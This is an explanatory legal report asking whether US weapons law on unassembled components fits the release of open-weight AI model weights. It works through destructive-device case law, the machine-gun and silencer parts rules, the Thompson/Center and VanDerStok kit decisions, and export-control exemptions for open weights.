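# Unassembled weapon components and open-weight AI models: does the law on kit parts fit released model weights?

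## What are unassembled components in weapons law, and what is an open-weight release?

In weapons law, unassembled components are parts that someone could assemble into a working weapon but has not yet assembled. United States law treats some collections of such parts as finished weapons, but not others. An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Weights do nothing until someone combines them with software and a computer to make a working system, and some of those systems can help with dangerous things. This similarity to unassembled weapon parts raises the question of whether the law should treat published weights as it treats the parts of a bomb or a gun.

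### Why weapons laws reach parts

The two most important statutes are the Gun Control Act and the National Firearms Act, and Congress wrote the relevant text of both in October 1968. The Gun Control Act, which followed the assassinations of John Kennedy, Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr., tightened the licensing of the firearms industry and barred sales to felons and some other groups. According to ATF, the federal bureau that enforces the gun laws, it also gave the federal government its first jurisdiction over "destructive devices", which include bombs, grenades and mines. Title II of the act rewrote the National Firearms Act, a 1934 law that works through taxes and registration, to cover destructive devices too. The definition therefore appears twice in the US Code, at 18 U.S.C. § 921(a)(4) and 26 U.S.C. § 5845(f).

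Neither definition comes with a stated reason for covering parts, but one can be inferred fairly easily. Covering parts lets the authorities act earlier and against more people. If the law covered only finished devices, a dealer could sell everything needed for one in a single box, and neither the dealer nor the customer would hold anything illegal. The law would apply to the customer only after assembly, since the definitions in the National Firearms Act count "putting together" a firearm as making one (reproduced in *26 USC Sec. 5845* by TRAC, a records clearinghouse at Syracuse University). It would not apply to the dealer at all.

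The machine-gun definition in the same section is the clearest example. It covers any combination of parts from which a person can assemble a machine gun, if one person has or controls the parts. Parts for converting an ordinary gun into a machine gun counted only in combination until 1986, when Congress added any single part designed "solely and exclusively" for conversion. ATF notes that the same 1986 law extended the definition of a silencer to combinations of parts. Both changes seem meant to close gaps that sellers could use, though Congress did not state that motive in the text.

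According to ATF, a person who already has an unregistered weapon of this class cannot register it late. The same applies to someone who owns a box of parts that counts as such a weapon.

Congress did not extend the idea to every type of weapon. The definitions of "rifle" and "shotgun" in section 5845 mention no combinations of parts. There is good reason to limit parts rules, because most parts have other uses, and a rule that covered every pipe and spring would apply to ordinary items in many homes. Every parts rule therefore has to specify which parts count and how close they must be to forming a weapon.

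### What a weights file contains, and what it lacks

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on numbers called weights, which are set during training by running the model on many examples. Large models have billions of them. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter from a 2024 report on open models by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights as the values a model has learned in order to meet an objective that its developers chose. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, likens the code that defines a model's structure to a building's blueprint, and the weights to the furniture that determines how people use the building. This comparison slightly understates the importance of the weights, since most of the expense of training goes into producing them.

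A weights file contains no readable text and no software to run, such as a chat window or a program that can browse the web or send an email. It also does not contain the training data, at least not in a form that anyone can reliably recover. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare this to having a finished cake and being unable to work out with confidence what went into it and how it was baked. They add that a model like Meta's Llama is not much use on its own, because even a chatbot requires engineers to build a system around the model.

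In their law review article, Nobel and his co-authors list eight components of that system, including training data and human labour, but four layers are enough to understand what happens when somebody uses a released model.

| Layer | What it does | Where a user gets it after an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | The release itself |
| Running code | Applies the weights to an input and produces an output | Usually a public program |
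| Agent software | Passes the model's output to other programs, collects the results and feeds them back in | Public software, or the user's own |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | The user's own machine, or a rented one |

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a fault in a website. The agent software adds standing instructions and any useful files to the request, then sends everything to the running code. The running code uses specialised chips to put this input through the weights and produce text. If the text is a command, the agent software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. The cycle repeats until the job is finished or the model gets stuck. In this report, "tooling" means the running code, the agent software and the connections to other programs. An "AI system" is the model together with its tooling and hardware.

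Nobel and colleagues observe that two systems with identical weights can behave very differently because of the software around them. This software often includes the filters that block dangerous requests, so a person who downloads only the weights does not get those filters.

The description of weights as a part comes from AI policy rather than weapons law. The 2024 government report took its definition of an AI model from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, which described a model as "a component of an information system".

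### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Developers differ in how much of this they release. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Its example is Olmo, from the research institute Ai2. Because Ai2 published the full training set and intermediate versions of the model, researchers could add new information to the data and watch the model memorise or forget it.

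Many models that people call open source, such as Meta's Llama, are open-weight. Meta kept Llama's training data private, and the licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. This difference matters less for the comparison with weapon parts than it does to the Open Source Initiative, because a person who wants to use a model or fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour) needs the weights but not the original training data.

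NTIA lists three consequences of releasing weights. First, other people can adapt the model for far less than it costs to train one from scratch, and some will remove its safeguards. Second, the developer can no longer see what users do and cannot take the model back, since anyone with a copy can pass it on. Third, users can run the model on their own or rented machines, which helps hospitals protect confidential records and equally helps people who want to avoid being monitored.

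Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, as among the most capable open-weight models in September 2026. He cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device.

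### Two questions inside the word "carve-out"

People who argue about open models often speak of a "carve-out", which conflates two questions. The first is whether a law covers loose parts, so that they count as the thing it regulates. The second is whether some further rule then exempts them. The distinction matters because a thing that no law covers needs no exemption, and an exemption from one law doesn't exempt it from another.

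The definition of a destructive device covers certain combinations of parts from which a person could readily assemble one. The same paragraph exempts, among other things, any device that was neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon, and any former weapon redesigned for signalling or for throwing a line to a ship.

The best-known exemption for weights is in export law, which generally does not control technology or software that its owner has made freely available to the public. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained that the control applied to closed models but not to open-weight ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, said the rule "carves out" open-weight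 models and objected that this left most open development outside the export rules. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the department planned to formally rescind the January 2025 rule by the end of the 2026 fiscal year.

Closed models have not had this protection. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers.

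Weapons law and export law treat free distribution in opposite ways. The National Firearms Act defines "transfer" to include giving a weapon away, so a kit maker cannot avoid the Act's transfer rules by charging nothing. Under export law, making an item freely available to everyone takes it outside the controls.

Other exemptions for open weights have appeared since. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models, and he thinks it should include them. By contrast, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a "safe harbor" for them. Both papers discuss whether to exempt open weights, while the comparison with weapon parts is first of all an argument for including them,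 because its supporters want the law to treat weights as more than a file of numbers.

### The comparison, and the obvious doubt

The strongest argument for the comparison is that a parts rule measures how little is needed to turn the parts into a weapon, and a released model seems to need little. The code to run it is public, as is much of the surrounding software, and cloud companies rent out the hardware. The weights are the part an ordinary criminal could never have produced. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) reports a 2024 speech in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this point. He said that a large model can cost more than $100 million, far beyond the budget of most cybercrime groups, but that once its weights are public, these groups can take them and fine-tune them. "I just think that's crazy," Hinton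 said. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre) covers another occasion, on which he compared the release of big models to being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain best known for electronic parts.

An open-weight release supplies only one layer of an AI system, whereas a parts kit supplies most of a weapon. Supporters of the comparison can reply that gun law already regulates one part, the frame or receiver, as a firearm even when it is sold alone, and that weights could be treated the same way. They can add that a kit makes only one weapon, while a single weights file can create an AI system on every computer able to run it.

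People who liken models to arms can still disagree about what to do with them. MacCarthy cites gun bans to argue that a government can usefully outlaw dangerous open models even if some criminals will still get them. *OSD 384*, an issue of Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, accepts much the same comparison but argues that the Second Amendment rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be in many hands, so people should have a right to own and share AI too.

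A bomb kit has one use and a general-purpose model has many, which is the obvious objection to comparing them. According to Nobel and his co-authors, Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records anywhere. They also describe WormGPT, a tool that criminals used to write malware and convincing phishing emails. It was built on GPT-J, an open model whose developers had not set out to make a tool for fraud. On this view, the harm comes from what a user does with the model afterwards, and a rule about parts would restrict the hospital as much as the fraudster. But many weapon parts also have innocent uses, and Congress still had to decide when a box of them counts as a bomb.

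## When do loose parts count as a destructive device, and which are exempt?

Section 5845(f) of the Internal Revenue Code defines a destructive device in three clauses, followed by a sentence of exemptions. The Gun Control Act's version, § 921(a)(4), uses almost identical language, and judges treat the two as one definition. Both laws also count a destructive device as a "firearm". An owner with a felony record can therefore be convicted twice over one box of parts, once for possessing an unregistered firearm and once for possessing a firearm at all.

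### The three limbs

The first category covers explosive, incendiary and poison-gas weapons: bombs, grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, missiles with a charge of more than a quarter of an ounce, and any "similar device". The second covers weapons that fire, or could readily be converted to fire, a projectile through a barrel more than half an inch wide, except shotguns that the government recognises as particularly suitable for sport.

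The third limb, the parts clause, covers "any combination of parts either designed or intended for use" in converting a device into one of the weapons in the first two limbs, if a person could readily assemble a destructive device from them. A prosecutor must therefore prove four things.

A single part is not enough because the law requires a combination of parts, but the parts need not be assembled. They must also be "designed or intended" for converting a device into a destructive device. An ATF guidebook page paraphrases this as "designed and intended", which would require the government to prove both. The statute uses "or", and most of the litigation comes from that word.

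The finished article must be a weapon that the other two limbs already cover. An early draft lacked this requirement, and the Treasury's general counsel pointed out that it used the term "destructive device" to define itself. Congress fixed this by adding a cross-reference. Judge Browning recounted this history in his dissent from Judge Byrne's opinion in *United States v. Oba* (1971), a case about dynamite. He traced the parts clause to a neighbouring amendment on kits for converting ordinary guns into machine guns, and thought the clause was meant only to stop people from evading the law by keeping a listed weapon in pieces. Without the cross-reference, he wrote, "the sum of the parts would exceed the whole", since a kit could be illegal even where the finished article was not.

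Last, assembly must be possible "readily". The statute does not define the word, so judges have had to.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, offers a simpler version of the test in its model jury instruction *Firearms—Destructive Devices—Component Parts* (2021). The government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly possessed components from which someone could readily assemble a destructive device, such as a bomb, grenade or mine; that the defendant intended to use the components as a weapon; and that the federal firearms register did not list them under the defendant's name.

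The model instruction's requirement of intent is stricter than the statute and some of the Ninth Circuit's own case law. In *United States v. Lussier* (1997), the court explained that the government could prove either that the parts were designed for converting a device into a destructive device or that the defendant intended to use them that way. The model instruction suits ordinary goods gathered for a bad purpose better than the dismantled parts of a military grenade, because the prosecution can rely on the design of the grenade parts.

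The defendant must also know of the features that bring a weapon under the Act, a rule the Fourth Circuit repeated in *United States v. Patrick Adamiak* (2025). Adamiak, whose collection included grenade launchers, had argued that a judge, not a jury, should decide whether they were destructive devices. The court rejected that argument and his claim that the statutes were too vague to enforce. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

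### Kirkland and the missing batteries

The fullest ruling on ready assembly concerns a partly built bomb that police found in a shoe box while searching Kenneth Kirkland's home under a warrant. It would not have worked without eight ordinary batteries, the only parts missing. An explosives expert testified that finishing it would take "a matter of minutes", and the jury convicted Kirkland of possessing an unregistered destructive device and of possessing one as a felon.

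On appeal, Kirkland did not deny that the parts were designed for a bomb. He argued that the parts clause applies only to someone who has every necessary component, and the government had offered no evidence that he owned any batteries. Writing for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, Judge Watford (2018) rejected this argument in *United States v. Kirkland*.

Watford reasoned that the clause doesn't require a complete set of parts, only parts from which a person could readily assemble a working device. "Readily" means quickly and easily. If something is missing, the jury has to consider whether the defendant could have both obtained it and added it quickly and easily. Household batteries met both conditions. Watford cited two earlier cases with the same outcome, one involving a device that lacked a piece of tape and the other a device that lacked a single small battery.

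He added that time and difficulty may depend on the builder's expertise. Oddly, the same box of parts could then count as a destructive device if an expert owned it but not if a beginner did.

Watford also relied on Congress's aim of stopping weapons before anyone used them. If the law required a complete set of parts, people could avoid it by holding back one cheap item until the last moment. Kirkland had held back the batteries, though he told police he did so because he knew the device might go off by accident once they were in.

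Kirkland predicted that courts would struggle to decide which parts a defendant must have. Watford disagreed, but he conceded that there are almost no fixed rules about which parts matter and that juries will have to decide case by case, which leaves an owner of parts with little certainty in advance.

The one fixed rule is that the defendant must possess the dangerous material itself. Appeals courts in the Fourth and Fifth Circuits had held that nobody can be guilty of possessing the parts of an explosive weapon without possessing the explosive, and Watford said the same would be true of incendiary material and poison gas. He based the rule on the text, because the first limb covers only explosive, incendiary and poison-gas weapons, and the parts clause follows its coverage. Kirkland had explosive material, so the rule did not help him and the Ninth Circuit did not strictly need to adopt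 it. Under the rule, ease of purchase is not the whole test, since a charge can succeed without a battery, which anyone can buy, but not without the explosive.

Judge Smith (1972) wrote for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Posnjak* that a defendant must possess "all of the necessary components". Taken literally, that requirement would have freed Kirkland. But the Second Circuit evidently does not take it literally, because in 2016 it upheld the conviction in the case of the missing tape.

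### When the owner's purpose matters

Kirkland's appeal was easy in one respect because nobody disputed what his parts were for. The harder cases involve goods that people buy for ordinary work, especially commercial dynamite. The federal appeals courts disagreed about dynamite almost from the start, and each court covers its own group of states and does not bind the others.

Richard Oba pleaded guilty over a bundle of dynamite that he had given to another man with instructions to set it off in Eugene, Oregon, but he kept the right to appeal on whether the bundle was a destructive device. Byrne thought the question "absurd". He wrote that a device can become a destructive device by "design or intent", and that Oba had admitted his intent. Browning dissented, arguing that the bundle was an ordinary blasting charge of the kind industry assembles every day, and that Congress had been concerned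 with military weapons and gangsters' guns. The government had not asked for Byrne's reading and had argued in its brief that intent was irrelevant.

Two more appeals courts then reached opposite conclusions within four days of each other. The Fourth Circuit decided *United States v. James Patrick Morningstar* on March 20, 1972. Morningstar had hidden commercial explosives on the grounds of his West Virginia college, and the trial judge dismissed the charges because he did not think they could be a destructive device. Judge Butzner reversed him. In his reading, the parts of a military bomb count because of their design, whatever their owner plans to do with them, but commercial explosives count only if the owner intends to turn them into a bomb. The government must prove that intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

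The facts were worse for the defence in Posnjak's case, decided on March 24. He and another nineteen-year-old sold 4,100 sticks of dynamite to an undercover federal agent, who had told them he was buying for a Cuban revolutionary group that wanted to blow up buildings and people. Smith called this "brutal indifference" but still reversed the conviction. Put together, the goods would have made a blasting charge, which is not one of the listed weapons, and in Smith's view no one's intent could make it one. He quoted an earlier trial judge who had compared dynamite to a parked car, which remains a car even though a driver could use it to kill.

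Smith accepted that the owner's intent matters when certain household goods could become either a petrol bomb or something harmless. But he suggested that courts should require some physical joining of the parts in such cases, because otherwise a person might "possess" a bomb just by having the right things somewhere in the kitchen, workshop or garage. Butzner set no such condition, and some of Morningstar's parts were loose.

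The main question is whether a charge of dynamite becomes a bomb when somebody means to bomb people with it. Most people would say yes, which favours Butzner. Smith's best argument is that if dynamite is a destructive device only in the hands of someone with a criminal plan, only criminals have to register it, and registering it amounts to a confession. Byrne had answered a similar objection by citing *United States v. Freed*, in which the Supreme Court held that the Act does not force people to incriminate themselves, partly because prosecutors cannot use the registration papers to prove earlier or simultaneous offences. Smith thought this answer worked only for weapons covered because of their physical nature, such as grenades, which an owner can register without admitting to any plan.

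Both judges also quoted the legislative record, but each quotation is weaker evidence than it looks. Smith cited Senator Dodd's assurance to a colleague that an earlier bill would not cover dynamite for mines and construction companies. By Smith's own account, Congress later added components to the definition. Butzner cited a House report that excluded devices not "intended for use as a weapon", but a conference committee later dropped the words about intended use.

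Butzner's view attracted more support. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (1977), the defendant relied mainly on two decisions that left unaltered dynamite out of the definition, while the government had five that included it when someone intends to use it as a bomb. The question also mattered less by then, because in 1970 Congress had made it a crime to transport explosives across state lines knowing that someone will use them to kill or injure. That law came too late to cover Posnjak's sale.

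A rule that depends on intent can also protect a defendant. Police searching Frank Fredman's house for guns found commercial blasting components in an open safe. The trial court convicted him, even though it found that the government had not proved that he meant to use them as a weapon. Judge Beezer (1987) reversed the conviction in *United States v. Fredman*. He accepted that the components could have done significant harm once assembled, but danger alone was not the test. He pointed out that, on the government's theory, a closed container of petrol in a garage could be a bomb. He contrasted Fredman's case with an earlier one in which the circumstances were good evidence of intent, because the defendants had dynamite, hand grenades and bomb-making equipment, and police caught them after a chase and a shootout.

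Beezer also had to decide what the owner must intend. The government argued that an intent to convert the components was enough. Beezer conceded that the text was ambiguous and followed earlier cases that required an intent to use the components as a weapon, the wording now in the model jury instruction. Smith, by contrast, had thought that only an intent to convert could matter and that an intent to do harm was irrelevant.

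In the last of these cases, the defendant himself wanted the jury to hear about his intentions. David Johnson, a maintenance worker at a Wisconsin department store, planted two homemade devices there and pointed one out to a manager. He later said they were hoaxes and he had wanted to play the hero by finding them. The trial judge kept this evidence from the jury, and Judge Ripple (1998) upheld that decision for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Johnson*.

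Ripple reviewed the earlier cases and concluded that a court should look first at the objective design of the parts. If they have no legitimate social or commercial use, the owner's intent is irrelevant. If they could have both a lawful and an unlawful use, the court then considers what the owner meant to do. Johnson's devices contained shrapnel and had no value except as weapons. His experts testified that the devices were so badly made that they probably would not have exploded, but Ripple did not think guilt should depend on the quality of the workmanship.

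This ordering explains most of the earlier results. Dismantled grenades count because of their design, while Morningstar's explosives and Fredman's components depend on intent. Posnjak's dynamite is harder to fit, because dynamite has many lawful uses and Ripple's second step would presumably have counted against a seller who had heard such a plan. Under Ripple, a lawful use does not exempt goods by itself, but it shifts the inquiry to the intent of the person holding them.

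### The exemptions

The first exemption in § 5845(f) covers any device "neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon". It matters most to people who use such devices in ordinary jobs. The House report gave the example of construction tools that use explosives.

"Designed" here refers to the object, not its owner's plans. The version of the definition that Congress passed in June 1968 also exempted things not "used or intended for use" as weapons, but Congress removed those words in October. Browning recognized that, with them in place, the owner of an unregistered grenade or mortar could escape liability by insisting that he would never fire it. In most of the circuits discussed here, a purpose-built weapon therefore stays within the definition even if its owner means no harm, although harmful intent can bring ordinary goods into it.

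The remaining exemptions are narrower. One covers former weapons redesigned for signalling, line throwing, fireworks, safety or similar uses. Another covers surplus ordnance that the Secretary of the Army has sold, lent or given away under certain provisions of military law. The last covers any other device that the government finds is unlikely to be used as a weapon, is an antique, or is a rifle that its owner intends to use solely for sport. The sporting rifle exemption is the only one in which the owner's intentions can help him, and it still requires an official finding.

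An exemption protects people less if they can use it only at trial. Byrne treated the exemption for non-weapons as a defence, which the prosecution must disprove beyond a reasonable doubt once the defendant raises it. Browning thought this gave miners and loggers poor protection. If the definition covered their explosives, they would have to register, pay the tax and seek approval before assembling each charge, or ignore the law and hope the defence worked. The Fourth Circuit dealt with the problem by requiring the government to prove the defendant's intent as part of its own case.

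None of these exemptions depends on whether a thing is in pieces, so a kit does not escape the definition by being a kit.

### Explosives sold unmixed

Federal explosives law is more lenient on loose parts than the National Firearms Act. Some explosives come as two components, and neither counts as an explosive until someone mixes them. According to ATF's *Binary Explosives* page (last updated in January 2026), the bureau does not generally regulate the sale or distribution of the components, even when a seller packages them together as a kit. It asks people to report thefts of the components but does not require them to.

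For most purposes, the U.S. Code defines explosives as compounds, mixtures or devices whose "primary or common purpose" is to function by explosion. The unmixed components of a binary explosive do not meet that description, and the definition has no equivalent of the parts clause that would allow ATF to count them together. ATF's *Are binary explosives subject to regulation under federal explosives laws?* likewise says that the compounds are not explosives, and so are not subject to control, until someone mixes them.

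Mixing the components changes this immediately, because ATF considers it manufacturing explosives. Anyone who mixes them to sell the mixture or use it in a business needs a manufacturer's licence. Under ATF's *Is a manufacturer’s license required to acquire and mix binary explosives?*, a farmer removing obstacles from his own land doesn't need this licence, but a contractor who removes stumps for others does. Even a private user needs a licence or permit to transport the mixture and must follow federal storage rules if he keeps it. People whom federal law bars from possessing explosives may not possess the mixture.

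This is the closest these rules come to exempting kits. One seller supplies both parts in one package, to be combined. Under the parts clause, those facts would be evidence that a person could readily assemble the product, but under explosives law they make no difference until the buyer combines the parts. Strictly, though, this is a gap in coverage, because the definition does not include the kit and no provision exempts it.

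The gap might not protect someone who bought such a kit to make a bomb. The Fourth Circuit reads § 5845(f) to cover ordinary goods that their owner intends to make into a weapon, so a prosecutor could try a charge under the parts clause. The defence would presumably cite Watford's fixed rule and argue that two unmixed components are not yet explosive material. *Kirkland* did not settle that point, because Kirkland had the explosive.

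### Parts of machine guns and silencers

The National Firearms Act's parts rules for machine guns and silencers differ from its parts clause for destructive devices, and the differences affect who is at legal risk. The silencer definition below is the current one, as quoted in a 2026 Fourth Circuit opinion.

| Weapon | When one part is enough | When several parts are enough | Must assembly be quick and easy? |
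|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive device | Never, under the parts clause | They are "designed or intended" for converting a device into a destructive device | Yes ("readily") |
| Machine gun | It is the frame or receiver, or is designed and intended "solely and exclusively" for conversion | They are "designed and intended" for conversion, or one person has or controls a set from which someone can assemble a machine gun | No |
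| Silencer | It is "intended only" for making a silencer | They are "designed or redesigned, and intended" for making a silencer | No |

The words "solely and exclusively" narrow the rule on single machine-gun parts, so it doesn't cover a spring that also fits an ordinary rifle. The words "or intended" broaden the destructive-device definition to cover dynamite, bottles and other things that nobody designed as weapon parts, if the owner intends to make a destructive device from them. The rule on combinations of silencer parts uses "and", so the government must prove both design and intent.

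The last part of the machine-gun rule has the broadest wording, because the parts don't have to be designed or intended for a machine gun, or be easy to assemble. Congress could be this strict because people seldom have a full set of machine-gun parts for innocent reasons. Bomb ingredients are often ordinary household items, which is probably why the parts clause for destructive devices requires more.

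Silencer parts can legally count as a silencer before they work. A jury convicted a man named Speed on three counts of unlawful possession, and he objected that the trial judge had told jurors a silencer need not be operable. The Fourth Circuit found the instruction accurate (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). Parts can meet the definition even if the owner might still have a manufacturing step to carry out, and Congress could easily have limited the law to working silencers.

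The law has no such parts clause for ordinary guns, so the question of parts kits went to the Supreme Court. According to the Federalist Society's summary, *Bondi v. VanDerStok* established that the Gun Control Act lets ATF regulate parts kits that a person can readily convert into working guns.

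## How unfinished can a kit be and still be regulated?

Congress wrote no parts clause for rifles, so judges had to decide whether a box of rifle parts is a rifle. In *United States v. Drasen*, dealers had sold complete kits for rifles with barrels under 16 inches, which the National Firearms Act covers. The trial court dismissed the charges over the kits because nobody had assembled them.

The Seventh Circuit (1988) reversed. The Act's definition of a rifle includes a weapon that someone could "readily" restore to firing condition, and the dealers argued that no one can restore a weapon that has never been assembled. On that reading, a dealer who assembled a kit and then took it apart would be selling a rifle, while an identical kit that had never been assembled would be legal. The court could not believe that Congress intended this. It also relied on a 1954 tax ruling that treated possession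 of enough parts to assemble a working firearm as possession of the firearm.

The dealers' kits were easy cases in one way, because they came as a few large sections that a buyer could quickly fit together. The court thought the government would have more trouble with a mixed collection of separate parts. It also imagined a kit missing one part that a shop next door sold, but did not say whether that kit would be regulated. The Ninth Circuit answered a similar question about bombs thirty years later in Kirkland's case, where the batteries were missing.

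Judge Manion dissented because he thought the dealers had no fair warning. Congress had written "combination of parts" into the definition of a machine gun but not into the definition of a rifle, so a dealer who read the law would not have learned that it covered kits. The majority replied that most rifle parts also fit unregulated rifles, so the phrase would have covered too much. That may explain why Congress avoided the phrase, but it hardly helps a dealer work out that the law still covered complete kits.

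### A kit with a lawful use

The question reached the Supreme Court through a claim for a $200 tax refund. Thompson/Center Arms made a single-shot pistol, the Contender, with a 10-inch barrel. In 1985 it briefly sold a kit containing a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. An owner of both could make a lawful rifle with the long barrel or an unlawful one with the short barrel, and the company printed warnings against making the short-barrelled rifle. ATF decided that the pistol and kit together were a short-barrelled rifle even unassembled, and that the company owed the tax for making one. Thompson/Center paid the tax and sued for a refund.

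In *Thompson/Center Arms Company v. United States* (1991), the Federal Circuit agreed with the company that a gun must actually be assembled to count as a short-barrelled rifle. Like Manion, Judge Mayer relied on the absence of the words "combination of parts" from the definition of a rifle, and he did not think judges should add them. He also pointed out that the parts in *Drasen* could only make an illegal gun, whereas hunters and target shooters had good uses for the Contender and its kit.

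The company won again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992), 5–4, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Souter, writing for three justices, rejected the Federal Circuit's rule. The Act defines "make" to include putting a firearm together, manufacturing one and "otherwise producing" one, and the last two would be redundant if only final assembly counted. He concluded that a person makes a regulated firearm by bringing together parts that can be assembled into nothing else, or by packaging an unregulated gun with parts whose only use with that gun is to convert it into a regulated one.

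The Contender kit's long barrel did give it another use. Souter found the Act ambiguous about such a package and decided for the company under the rule of lenity, which resolves doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The case was not a prosecution, but he applied the rule because the same definition decides whether an owner has committed a crime, and the Act did not require prosecutors to prove that the owner knew he was breaking the law.

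Justices Scalia and Thomas also relied on lenity, but they doubted whether unassembled parts could be a rifle at all. Justice White, writing for the four dissenters, agreed with Souter that such parts could be a rifle, and he saw no basis in the Act for excusing parts that also had a lawful use.

Seven of the nine justices therefore accepted that a set of loose parts can count as a finished weapon even when the definition does not mention parts. The Contender kit did not count as one because its parts could be used to build something legal. The amount of work involved had little effect on that result.

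A token lawful use would probably not be enough to keep a kit from being regulated. The *Drasen* dealers made a similar argument, that their kits included a muzzle attachment that would have brought the barrel up to the legal length. The Seventh Circuit replied that a removable attachment is not part of the barrel. The Contender ruling also doesn't apply straightforwardly to bombs, because the parts clause covers loose parts and allows a prosecutor to rely on the owner's intent.

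### The 21-minute pistol

The Gun Control Act, which applies to ordinary guns, defines a firearm differently. Its definition covers "any weapon (including a starter gun)" that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It separately covers the "frame or receiver of any such weapon". Businesses that make or sell these items need a federal licence, must keep records, and must run background checks on most buyers. Manufacturers and importers must also mark the items with serial numbers.

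Some companies began selling kits that buyers could finish at home, and argued that none of these duties applied because a kit was not a firearm. In 2022 ATF responded with a rule extending its definition of a firearm to parts kits and partly finished frames and receivers that a person could readily complete.

Manufacturers, home gunsmiths and others sued before the rule took effect. A federal judge in Texas struck it down, and the Fifth Circuit largely agreed. It held that the Act did not cover any parts kit, no matter how complete or easy to assemble.

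The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that position by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch focused his opinion on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part needed for a semi-automatic pistol. ATF had given the kit to someone who had never seen one before, and that person made a working gun in 21 minutes using common tools and instructions from public YouTube videos.

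Gorsuch first had to show that the unassembled kit was a "weapon". He relied on the linguistic concept of an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make. Such nouns usually identify a thing by its intended function, and speakers sometimes use them for unfinished objects when that function is clear. A writer may call her draft a novel, and someone who has just bought an IKEA table will call it a table while it is still in its box. Most people would call a rifle taken apart for cleaning a weapon. Gorsuch thought an ordinary speaker might also call this kit a weapon, especially given its name.

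He found support in the Act's mention of starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events. Manufacturers deliberately block a starter gun's barrel, so it generally does not fire bullets and is not designed to. Yet Congress listed it as a weapon, so "weapon" must include some things that do not work yet. The example also helped him interpret "readily", because a starter gun can meet the definition only if a person can readily convert it to fire bullets. An earlier appeals court had found that someone with no special knowledge could do this in less than an hour with a tool from a hardware store. The Polymer80 kit took no more time, skill or equipment to complete, so it met the definition too.

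Gorsuch used the hour as a comparison, not a limit. He did not say that a kit needing ninety minutes would escape regulation, and he declined to say where the line falls. He compared the difficulty to the old puzzle about a heap of sand. If someone removes the grains one at a time, the heap eventually stops being a heap, but nobody can say exactly when. Just as a few lines of prose are not a novel and a pile of unfinished logs is not a table, some kits will be too incomplete or too awkward to assemble to count as weapons. Courts will have to identify those kits in later cases.

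The plaintiffs argued that the gun definition covers no kits because Congress had expressly covered combinations of parts for destructive devices and silencers but not for ordinary guns. Gorsuch called this "perhaps their best argument." He agreed that the gun definition is narrower, but not that it therefore excludes every kit.

The difference in wording still matters. A collection of gun parts must already be something people would call a "weapon" before anyone asks how quickly it could be finished. The parts clause has no such requirement, so bomb parts can count even if nobody would ordinarily call them a bomb. *VanDerStok* is therefore a weak guide to how incomplete a bomb kit can be, and the heap problem mainly limits gun kits.

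### What the Court left undecided

The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, attacking the rule as a whole rather than its use against a particular product. The government argued that such a challenge fails if the rule is valid in at least some cases. The plaintiffs' briefs did not dispute this, so Gorsuch assumed that test applied. Under it, one qualifying kit and one qualifying frame were enough to uphold the rule.

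Justice Alito dissented only because he thought the Court should not have assumed that this was the right test, and he wrote that he would have joined the majority if it was. He agreed that the Act covers the Polymer80 kit, so eight justices held that view. He described the decision as covering two extreme products, the 21-minute kit and a frame that needed a few minutes' work. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with Gorsuch, told readers to rely on the majority opinion, not the dissents, for what the Court had held.

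Justice Thomas, the ninth justice, thought it absurd to uphold a definition because it correctly covers one item. He wrote that if a law defined a motorcycle as a two-wheeled motor vehicle with pedals, a regulation that added "any motorized vehicle" would plainly be wrong, even though some such vehicles are motorcycles.

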